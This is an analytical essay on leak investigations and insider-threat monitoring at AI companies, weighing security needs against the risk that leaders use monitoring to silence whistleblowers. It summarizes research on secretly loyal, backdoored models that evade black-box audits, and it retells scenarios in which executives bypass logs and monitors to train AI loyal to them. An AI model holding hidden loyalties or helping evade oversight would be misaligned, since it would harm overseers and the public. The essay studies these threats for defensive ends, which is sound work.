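# Leak investigations and insider-threat monitoring turned against would-be whistleblowers

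## What leaking, whistleblowing and insider threat mean

Insider-threat monitoring means watching what an organization's staff do on its systems, devices and premises, in order to catch spies, thieves and saboteurs among them. A leak investigation starts from a disclosure and tries to identify who made it. Governments and large companies do both. The same tools can also help an employer identify someone who revealed grave wrongdoing by its leaders, or frighten a potential whistleblower into keeping quiet. This is a particular concern at companies that build advanced AI, because some researchers fear that a company's leaders could use such a system to take power in secret, and that only a few employees would be in a position to notice.

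The same disclosure can be accurately described in two ways, as an invented case shows. An engineer at an AI company finds an eleven-page internal memo saying that the company's newest model failed a safety test badly and that two executives told staff to leave the result out of a report to the regulator. She prints the memo and gives it to a journalist. The head of security could write that a trusted employee removed confidential material and passed it to an outsider, while the engineer's lawyer could write that she revealed a danger executives had hidden.

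Companies and their former staff argue over these labels. According to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, many of the biggest stories in technology began with an insider and a set of documents, and the companies sometimes respond that the source was merely a disgruntled employee.

### Three words for overlapping things

A *leak* is an unauthorized disclosure of an organization's confidential information, whatever the motive. The engineer's disclosure was a leak because it was unauthorized.

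*Whistleblowing* is disclosure by an insider of what they reasonably believe is wrongdoing or serious danger, to someone who may be able to act on it. This adapts a definition by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, which covers current or former members who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control. *The Sound of Silence*, a research review on the website of Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes their definition as perhaps the most frequently used. The word "reasonably" includes people who turn out to be wrong but excludes wild guesses. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) also allows for honest mistakes, since it models the choices of members who "believe they have evidence" of wrongdoing.

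"Serious danger" is included because a company can do something very dangerous without breaking a law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A later section covers what the law protects today.

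Much whistleblowing involves no leak. If the engineer had taken her memo to the company's board, she would have reported wrongdoing to people able to act on it, and the information would have stayed inside the company. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide for businesses, puts the great majority of reports in this category. It calls them "internal reporting" and uses "external whistle blowing" for reports to the press or a government agency. The guide warns that when an organization punishes internal reports, bad practices typically get worse until somebody feels obliged to go outside. Many leaks may therefore begin as internal reports that nobody acted on.

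An *insider threat* is the risk that a person with authorized access harms the organization, by theft, sabotage, spying or disclosure. The term reflects the employer's point of view. *Defining Insider Threats*, an overview by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage, terrorism, sabotage and workplace violence. The *insider threat* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, has a shorter list that also includes disclosure, espionage and terrorism.

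CISA sorts insiders partly by motive. It separates negligence and accident from intentional threats, which it describes as acts to harm an organization for personal benefit or out of a personal grievance, and it gives leaking sensitive information as an example of an intentional threat. Someone who harms her employer for the sake of strangers has neither motive. CISA revised its longer guide for insider-threat programmes on September 9, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports additions on remote work, visitor screening, employees who leave on bad terms, and AI used to manipulate or deceive, but none on whistleblowers.

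These are short texts for security managers, who mostly do face thieves and careless colleagues, and a person can be both a whistleblower and a source of harm to the firm, so this should not be read as hostility. But a manager who learned the subject from them would classify the engineer as malicious, because they offer no other category that fits her. He would probably also overlook the two executives, although CISA's definition does not exempt senior people. It defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them, and CISA counts corruption among the harms that insiders do.

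### What employers record

*Monitoring* is the collection and analysis of what staff do on an employer's systems, devices and premises. Its main product is the access log, which records who opened which file, message or system, and when. Some employers keep little beyond sign-in times, while others run software that captures keystrokes and screenshots. The usual kinds of record all have routine purposes, and each would contain some trace of the engineer's evening or a revealing gap.

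| What the employer records | Usual purpose | The engineer's evening |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts: sign-ins, locations, permissions | Spotting stolen passwords and access that people no longer need | Signed in at 6:52 p.m. from her own desk |
| Messages: email and workplace chat, sometimes with keyword searches | Stopping confidential data from going out; handling fraud and harassment complaints | No message about the memo |
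| Files: who opened, copied or changed what | Protecting trade secrets; repairing damage after a break-in | Opened the memo twice |
| Devices: installed software, USB drives, sometimes screens and keystrokes | Catching malicious software and bulk copying; checking on remote work | No drive connected |
| Badges: doors and times | Keeping strangers out; knowing who is inside in an emergency | Left the building at 7:31 p.m. |
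| Printing: document, user, time | Sharing out costs; tracing paper copies of secrets | Printed eleven pages at 7:14 p.m. |

Security professionals want records of user activity for leaks to the press as well as for theft. In *Conducting User Activity Monitoring Using Existing IT Infrastructure*, the cybercrime investigator Max Alexander (2019) argued for such monitoring with two examples. One was a former Tesla employee accused of exporting sensitive data to unknown third parties, and the other was a senior US Treasury employee charged with leaking to the media about reports of suspicious financial activity. He called both "devastating breaches of trust". They may have been, but the two acts could differ in every respect that matters to the public and still leave much the same activity records.

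### Four people, one log

Now keep the right-hand column of that table exactly as it is and change the person.

If she is a spy who gives the pages to a foreign intelligence service for pay, this is a leak and an insider threat but not whistleblowing. If she is a gossip who shows the memo to a friend over dinner because it is a good story, that is also a leak but not whistleblowing, because the friend can do nothing about the danger and she doesn't much care whether he can. If she is the conscientious engineer of the original case and the executives did bury the result, she is a whistleblower. She is still a whistleblower if the executives had in fact moved the result to a separate confidential filing, which the regulator received in full and she had no permission to open, because her belief was reasonable given what she could see.

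The log has the same six entries in all four cases. The cases differ in who received the pages, why she handed them over, and whether the executives really hid anything. The log doesn't record the recipient, whom she met outside the building, or her reasons. Other documents would show whether the executives hid anything, but an investigator looking for the source of a leak has no need to read them, because he can establish who printed the memo without checking whether it is true.

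Fuller records would help him somewhat. A spy who works for months may copy far more than her job calls for, and an email from a work account would name its recipient. But a message to a newspaper could be gossip, a justified report or a mistaken one, and a whistleblower with a large wrong to prove may also copy a great deal. Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that it is incredibly difficult to tell malice from simple error or a hijacked account when somebody uses legitimate credentials. His firm profits from that difficulty, but his observation fits the four engineers. Their case is harder than the one he describes, because all four acted deliberately and from their own accounts.

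Somebody therefore has to judge where the line falls. *The Sound of Silence* reports that experts regard it as thin and fuzzy, and that they draw it mainly by the kind of act the person reported and by whether the person seems to have acted for personal gain or for others. Under the definition used here, motive is not decisive, so an engineer with a grudge who takes true evidence to a regulator has still blown the whistle. But her perceived motive will affect how her employer treats her, and in most companies the people judging that motive work for the executives named in her evidence.

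### A covert power grab

In the extreme version of the case, the secret is a *covert power grab* rather than a buried test result. This is a secret attempt by a few leaders to take control of a company's AI, or to use that AI to take control of a state, which lawful overseers would stop if they knew about it. The leaders don't need soldiers at the outset, but they do need the AI to obey them and everyone else to believe that it doesn't.

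A hidden loyalty is one way to bring this about. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a research paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing, and names an executive at an AI company as one possible beneficiary. According to the paper, people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models in a way that escapes black-box audits, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. These demonstrations fall well short of control of a government, and the remaining steps exist only in scenarios.

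The most detailed of these is AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a piece of fiction from a forecasting group. The chief executive of a leading AI company has private use of a model that refuses no request and keeps no record of their conversations. Other AIs monitor the company's development work, mainly to catch spies and hackers. After Chinese spies are found at the company, he tells a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a secret insider-threat investigation, and they quietly grant him the access he lacks. With the monitors and logs no longer an obstacle, copies of his model train the company's next AI to serve him. Nobody else notices, partly because secrecy has left the company's teams barely talking to each other.

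AI Futures Project lists the story's strong assumptions: developers can give AIs the goals they want, nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company is far ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive is hungry for power. Members of AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI, provided that the AIs themselves do not take over, at 2% to 20%. They call these figures guesses. The scenario is more useful for considering who would know, which here means the few people who granted the access and perhaps a colleague who wondered about a gap in the logs.

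Without disclosures from insiders, outsiders would know very little about the risks of AI systems. AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protections work. In 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, it said, current and former employees were "among the few people" who could hold the companies to account. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names. The signatories were arguing for their own right to speak, and some governments have since legislated, including California, which widened protection for staff at frontier AI companies in 2025. The argument is strongest for systems that a company has not yet released.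 Dangers can arise while only the company is using a model, as Transformer points out, and at that stage no customer or independent researcher has seen it.

The same few people would leave tracks on their employer's systems. Any evidence of a hidden loyalty, such as a strange set of training data, a permission granted late at night or a monitor that stopped reporting for an hour, is on the company's computers. An employee who has seen one odd thing and wants to know whether it means anything must look for others, sometimes in files outside her normal work, using an account that the company logs. Security teams treat that kind of access as a warning sign.

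### Deterring and identifying

Monitoring can *deter* a would-be whistleblower from reporting, or *identify* her after she has reported or while she is still gathering proof. The evidence for each effect is of a different kind.

Deterrence depends on what a would-be whistleblower believes. If she thinks the company reads every message, she may say nothing, even if the system records little or nobody has looked at the logs for a year. Identification depends on what the company records and whether someone searches it. Monitoring can therefore identify people it didn't deter. Some have never heard of it, and others report even though they fully expect their employer to find them.

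An employer that wants to keep a secret gains much more from preventing a disclosure than from identifying the source afterwards. If it identifies the engineer after the journalist has published, it can dismiss her as a warning to others, but the memo is already public. If it catches her at the printer, or deters her from printing the memo at all, the memo stays secret. Deterrence is also harder to measure, because identifying a source leaves evidence in dismissals, lawsuits and news reports, while a disclosure that was deterred leaves no record to count.

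AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, followed 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which involved AI safety. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the cases from that one year outnumber those from nearly a decade in which the insider's name is known. The number of sources per case ranged from one to more than 30, and most went to the press, so monitoring had not silenced everyone. The preference for anonymity fits the fear of retaliation that an AIWI partner organization describes there, but AIWI chose the cases itself, and the list cannot include people who thought about reporting and decided against it. The cases also vary in subject. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, which is close to the engineer's memo, while others described stalled data-centre deals, which is closer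 to business news. Another case concerns a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly built to compare published articles with internal messages and documents and find out who had had access to the leaked information.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how serious the dangers are. Some think AI companies hold things so valuable to thieves and hostile states that they must watch their own staff closely. Others think leaders intent on serious wrongdoing could use that monitoring against anyone who might expose them. Still others think no amount of monitoring can keep serious wrongdoing hidden.

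## The case that AI companies must watch their own staff closely

People who want AI companies to watch their staff closely point first to the risk that someone could steal a model's *weights*, the very long list of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND that introduced the security levels now common in this debate, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief could ignore every restriction the developer places on its customers, and the developer could not take the copy back.

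Stolen model weights would give a rival company a product, and they might also help a hostile state carry out cyberattacks or biological research. Supporters of close monitoring therefore treat such theft as a matter of national security as well as trade secrets.

AI companies' methods are worth stealing too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who learned the latest methods could skip years of that work. Weights fill whole servers, but an engineer can remember a method and may be able to pass it on in one conversation.

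Employees already have access that an outside hacker would have to gain. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, although they disagreed about much else. RAND's report also explains why loyalty is a weak defence. A foreign agent can hide who he is and fit his story to the employee's beliefs. He might talk about openness to an employee who thinks the company should be more open, or about a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. On this view, a company has reason to worry about its most conscientious staff as well as its greediest, because a sincere engineer who believes she is passing a memo to a campaign group may be passing it to a spy.

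Monitoring staff accounts also helps against outsiders who have stolen them, since these intruders would at first look like staff. According to a Reuters investigation published by NDTV in November 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. The researchers reported what they had found, and OpenAI thanked them.

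### Five levels of security

The 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and two who specialized in insider threats. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
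| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and much more access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

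The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL2 the company already records every "sensitive interaction", meaning any direct access to the weights or to code and settings that affect their security, in a log that people can add to but not edit. But RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and called them one of the biggest risks to a system that stops at that level.

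At SL3, staff can no longer make their own copies of the weights, and most work through software that lets them use or adjust the model without extracting it. Another option lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but limits how much data comes out. The report suggests a quota of one gigabyte per person per month and, as an example, 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model, and all 50 working together would need about 20 months. The report recommends a generous margin, because a thief could shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely and still have a good one.

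Other SL3 rules concern people rather than data. No more than 20 people may be able to copy the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve a full copy of the weights. The company must check every employee's background and, every six months, extensively screen those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It must train staff to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues, since a US Defense Department study found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. It must also tell staff that it monitors their use of the weights, to deter disloyal employees.

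Working under SL4 would feel more like working at a military site than at a technology company. Staff leave their phones outside. Guards and digital systems control every route to the machines that hold the weights, and even two employees together cannot get in without further approval. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can see them and object. Employees with direct access join a programme comparable to the one the US military uses to judge the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons. Some monitoring systems are invisible to most employees. The company also occasionally tests its employees' integrity. The report concedes that nobody knows how well such tests predict behaviour, and bases its case for them on evidence that some deter misconduct.

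At SL5, nobody is ever alone with the system. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less on each higher level. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a number in the low tens, and others replied that such a deep cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The most controversial measures were those that most harmed productivity, collaboration and workplace culture, as many insider controls do.

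### Standards and promises since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5, the top security level in the 2024 report, into requirements for data centres. The aim is rules that developers can update and that slow their work no more than necessary.

The work of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues matters more for staff, because protecting ideas means restricting the people who have them. Its central principle is compartmentalization, which means each team learns only the sensitive research its work requires. At their second level, this is an informal habit. The third adds formal classification of data and an insider-threat programme. At the fourth and fifth, a company may have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and vet them to government standards. Experts at their workshops consistently gave the highest priority to *human intelligence*, the recruiting,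 tricking or questioning of people, and worried about careless talk at conferences as well as betrayal.

The companies' promises were less specific when the first report appeared. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. These voluntary frameworks call for stronger protection of more dangerous models, often by naming the kinds of attacker the protection should withstand. In 2024 RAND wrote that such frameworks had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

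In November 2026, OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, and that its security programme covers attacks by insiders. These statements don't cover what the company records about its employees or who may search those records.

### What each measure records

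Every insider control produces information about staff as a by-product. The 2024 report names the holder in only a few cases, so the entries marked "probably" in the last column are inferences.

| Measure, and the level where it first applies | What it records about staff | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting (SL3) | Each person's background, with a fresh check every six months for those with access | Probably the security or personnel department |
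| Need-to-know access (basic form at SL1, caps on numbers at SL3) | Who may open what, plus lockouts and suspicious sign-ins | The security team |
| Logging of sensitive interactions (SL2) | Who touched the weights or the code around them, and when | The security team, probably; at SL4 the hardware itself prevents editing |
| Two-person approval (SL3) | Who asked, who agreed and perhaps who refused | Probably the engineering and security teams |
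| Device control (monitoring software at SL2, phone ban at SL4) | Which machines connect, and what is on them | Probably the security team |
| Monitored workspaces (cameras and badge readers at SL2, a log of every entry to the weights' location at SL4) | Who was where, and when | The company for badges; the company or the building's operator for cameras |
| Reports by colleagues (SL3) | What other people found odd about someone | Probably the security team |
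| Hidden monitoring and integrity tests (SL4) | How people behave when they don't know that anyone is checking | Probably a few people within the security team |

Nearly all of this information ends up inside the company, most of it with one department. This helps someone hunting a spy, who can compare a badge record with a file log and a colleague's remark about odd working hours. Whether the arrangement works well depends on who directs the department and whether anyone outside it can see how it uses the records.

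### Two engineers

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US agents had arrested in March 2024. NDTV reported that he was charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology on behalf of China. Limits on copying model weights would not help against this kind of document theft, but need-to-know rules and file logs might.

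The second case is still an unproven allegation. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, on September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. According to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed him.

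Most of the evidence against him comes from the kinds of record in the table above. Prosecutors say cameras recorded him several times near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and on October 5 recorded him going in and looking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended. He had allegedly used an internal search tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts. NDTV reports that he had asked the tool which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. Investigators also linked his spouse to a chatbot account that contained questions about building and hiding recorders.

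Nobody has publicly established that the Saudi government directed him or received any recording. No court had tested the allegations when National Herald reported the charge.

If the allegations are true, the case supports both monitoring and its critics. OpenAI had the records to build a case within days, which would hardly have been possible without cameras and search logs. But those records seem to have mattered only after somebody found the device, which investigators believe had been in place for about two days. The 2024 report's limits on access to weights would not have stopped it. The report also recommends sweeping the premises for unauthorized devices at SL3, perhaps monthly, which might have found the device or might have come weeks too late.

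Two cases are weak evidence of how common insider theft is. Only insiders who are caught end up in court, and a company with poor records would catch fewer of them. Supporters of monitoring can therefore fairly argue that the count is too low, but this argument doesn't show how many thefts go undetected.

### Employees who wanted tighter controls

Some employees share managers' view. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that some OpenAI staff had been telling the company since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022 that its security was too loose. These staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. One reason was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects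 unrelated to their own work. The store's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Three people also said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which staff often modified.

Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner warned of Chinese infiltration in a 2023 internal memo, and that OpenAI later denied the memo led to his dismissal.

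OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said the shared store contains neither all its code nor its model weights, and that it has restricted access to sensitive work. Two people told Reuters that the company has begun to change its approach, and one said that in August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure. The employees' account and the company's may both be accurate, since the employees mostly described earlier years and the company mostly described the present.

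These employees wanted stricter controls on themselves, which is some evidence that the case for monitoring is more than an excuse for executives to spy on staff. They were also whistleblowers, because they reported a serious danger to the board.

### Honest reporters and lawful channels

Controls that catch spies will also catch honest people, such as the engineer who printed the memo about the buried safety test. Supporters of close monitoring can reply that she could have reported what she knew through a lawful channel instead of printing anything. The security literature includes such channels. At SL3, staff can easily report any security risk to leadership, which must investigate it. At SL4, they have instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "whistleblower reporting and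 protection" among the insider measures at their second level, which they consider cheap and ordinary. If such a channel works, an employee who goes around it puts everyone at greater risk, because she cannot be sure who will end up with the documents.

That "if" matters a great deal. A report to leadership is fine when the suspect is a colleague with a hidden USB stick, but the engineer's suspects are two executives. The SL4 instructions do allow for reports that bypass the company's leaders, but they concern access to the weights, and hiding a test result involves no illegitimate access. She also needs the recipient to believe her. If she reports from memory, a regulator has to ask the company for the memo, and the executives may learn that someone has talked before anyone has secured a copy.

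OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution about internal reporting, even where the channel is open. Employees raised concerns about weak security with the company's leaders, including the board, and some came away thinking that little would happen. The leaders could have accepted that complaint without admitting any wrongdoing. An employee who accuses the leaders themselves has less reason to expect a fair hearing.

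### Controls that bind leaders too

Supporters also argue that strict controls would make a covert power grab harder. A chief executive who wants to train a secretly loyal model, or to take a private copy of an existing one, needs access to the weights and the code around them. Under the stricter levels, he needs other people's approval, any change waits a day where colleagues can see it, and his actions are logged in hardware that he cannot edit. RAND wants the security team at SL4 to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, including those that leadership asks for. At SL5, special hardware could prevent any individual or group from taking the weights out. Loose controls like those OpenAI's employees described would leave such a leader much freer.

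This argument is good against a leader who acts alone but weaker against one with accomplices. Two-person approval would not have stopped the chief executive in AI Futures Project's story if both approvers were among his few compliant employees. The 2024 report also lists attacks in which some or all of a company's executives cooperate with an outsider who wants the weights. Its remedies, such as vetting investors and telling staff how to reach the FBI, work only if someone outside the group learns of the outsider's request and is willing to refuse or report it.

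## The case that leaders could turn the same monitoring on whistleblowers

The chief executive in AI Futures Project's story needed a few people to help him and everyone else to stay quiet. Monitoring could help him with everyone else. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A covert power grab needs some insiders to know about it or suspect it.
2. If one of them exposed it, other people could stop it.
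3. Monitoring raises the chance that the employer identifies whoever exposes it.
4. The company's leaders control the monitoring.
5. So the leaders can lower the chance of exposure.

People can reasonably dispute each premise, and the dispute depends partly on how a power grab would work.

### How a few people could take power

The main account of such a power grab is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They note that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that surpassed top human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy would weaken this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. All of this requires AI far more advanced than any that existed when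 they wrote.

In their invented example, set in 2030, Nathan Reeves runs a US government project that has taken over frontier AI development. He gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make all future systems loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing wrong. The military deploys drones and tanks that run on these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

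The plan depends heavily on secrecy. Davidson and colleagues think executives could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models by arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability, and that employees would struggle to stop them. The executives could also hide how capable those models were, since nothing in April 2025 required a company to publish what its internal models could do.

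The three researchers see insiders, especially senior executives, as the greatest threat to information security. They want controls that hold even against executives, such as dividing the work so that nobody can influence every stage of training and having other people review all code. They concede that two people could still conspire to write and approve a bad change.

They give whistleblowers a smaller role. They call for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a "failsafe measure" for cases where other kinds of transparency fail. They also want government oversight of military AI research to involve enough people that whistleblowers would reliably notice a coming coup, and AI systems that alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. They propose monitoring mainly as a safeguard against plotters, so the idea that plotters might use it themselves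 needs separate support.

### Whether anyone would know

At present, somebody would probably notice an attempt to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI model. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that this would take so much technical work that it would be very hard to hide. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, describes a similar plot in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. Even a group that small would probably rely on colleagues who prepare data or run the computers, and some of them might wonder what the work was for.

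Automation could make the first premise false. Once AI systems do the research, a chief executive could order them to plant the loyalty without any other human knowing, as Davidson and colleagues point out. That would be bad news, because there would be no potential whistleblowers, and so the leader would not need to find or frighten any.

But Reeves would have to get to that point first. He replaced his researchers gradually, and each of them could see it happening. A researcher who loses access to a system that her chief executive still uses has seen something a regulator would want to know about, even though it is not a coup. The premise therefore holds for a limited period, when monitoring matters most. That period may be short if AI takes over research quickly. Secrecy about the AI itself could make things worse. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*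 objects to secretly training AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, partly because doing so would concentrate power.

### Whether exposure would stop it

Small groups have taken over countries because larger groups stood aside. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They say other forces may fail to intervene partly because people don't understand what is happening until it is too late. An early warning could remove that confusion, and many people would have a motive to act on it. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about their report, one participant argued that a coup leader could not easily use humans to control his AI systems, because most humans would oppose his agenda.

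There is some evidence that exposure changes what AI companies do. AIWI studied six cases in which the whistleblower's name is known, and in all six the company changed something. But the changes were small compared with abandoning a power grab. After Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures, Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. AIWI also counted only cases that became public.

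An accusation as strange as a planned coup would be hard to believe without proof. In the forum discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, which is about companies that might hide very rapid AI progress, one commenter thought a whistleblower would need to take evidence with her, such as a model's outputs, logs of its work or a large amount of internal correspondence.

Outside auditors might not be able to settle the matter, because black-box audits often miss a planted loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors did better once they knew whom the model served, but their detection rate stayed low. Checking the training data, by contrast, reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty. This suggests that a whistleblower can help investigators a little by naming the beneficiary and much more by leading them to the training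 data.

Even good evidence might not help if nobody had the skill or power to act on it. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one project were far ahead of the rest, outsiders might be unable to check its systems for secret loyalties. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leans against merging AI development into a single project because of the risk of concentrated power, though with great uncertainty.

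Public anger might also become less effective. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, credits much of its success to companies' fear that their staff will decide the company is the bad guy, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. A leader who has replaced most of his staff with AI has less reason to fear this, so the second premise is more plausible early in a plot, when he still needs other people.

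### Whether monitoring would identify the source

A whistleblower needs proof, and gathering it exposes her to monitoring. If she opens the training data or copies messages, the company's systems record it, and a leak-finding tool like the one OpenAI reportedly built could help link her to a published article.

A sceptic could answer that monitoring adds little in a case like this. If only twenty people know a secret, the leaders can start with twenty suspects even without logs. A careful source can also photograph a screen with her own phone and see a lawyer on her day off.

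This is a good reply for people inside the plot, whom the leaders would suspect anyway. It works less well for an employee outside the plot who looks into something odd. The leaders have no reason to suspect her until they see in the logs what she has opened, so monitoring could make her the only suspect when she would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

### Whether leaders control the monitoring

In most companies, leaders direct the people who do the monitoring. A chief executive can ask the security team to find the source of a leak without explaining why the leak matters to him, and the team can investigate in good faith. If he has also obtained unmonitored access for himself, the records will cover everyone's activity except his.

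A company's directors, lawyers and security staff with consciences could stop this, but leaders sometimes prevail over them. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) recounts that members of OpenAI's board voted in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. He was back within days, and the board had new members. That dispute was not about a covert power grab, and the directors could act without his agreement. Still, the outcome could have discouraged anyone at OpenAI who was considering a complaint to the board about the company's leaders.

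Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information about how a company uses its AI with many trusted people, including officials, legislators from all the main parties and independent auditors. This would weaken the leaders' control if the outsiders were independent. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* worried that they might not be, because politicians who feared a coup could install their own allies to supervise the companies.

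Leaders also have reasons to avoid keeping records of themselves. Davidson and colleagues note that logs can create legal risk for a company, since a court may demand them as evidence. That is a reasonable argument for logging less, and a chief executive with something to hide could make it whether or not they believed it.

### What the argument amounts to in numbers

The conclusion is only that leaders can lower the chance of exposure. How much they can lower it depends on how employees respond.

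Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in salary and company shares if she were dismissed. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will identify and dismiss her for whistleblowing, her expected cost is $200,000. If monitoring raises that chance to 60%, her expected cost is $1.2 million.

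Suppose an employee would give up $500,000 of her own money to see wrongdoing exposed, but could lose $2 million if she reports it. She will accept at most a 25% chance of that loss, so she reports when the chance is 10% and stays silent when monitoring raises it to 60%. Monitoring changes the decisions only of people who would give up between $200,000 and $1.2 million. A colleague who would give up $3 million reports either way, and one who would give up only $50,000 never does. Nobody knows how many employees fall within that range, and few people would have such an exact figure in mind. The calculation also treats a 60% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $1.2 million, but someone with a mortgage might find the risk worse.

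One disclosure may be enough, so the number of people who know matters as well as how likely each is to disclose. If *n* people know and each would disclose with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance that each discloses | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% |
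| 100 | 1% | 63% |

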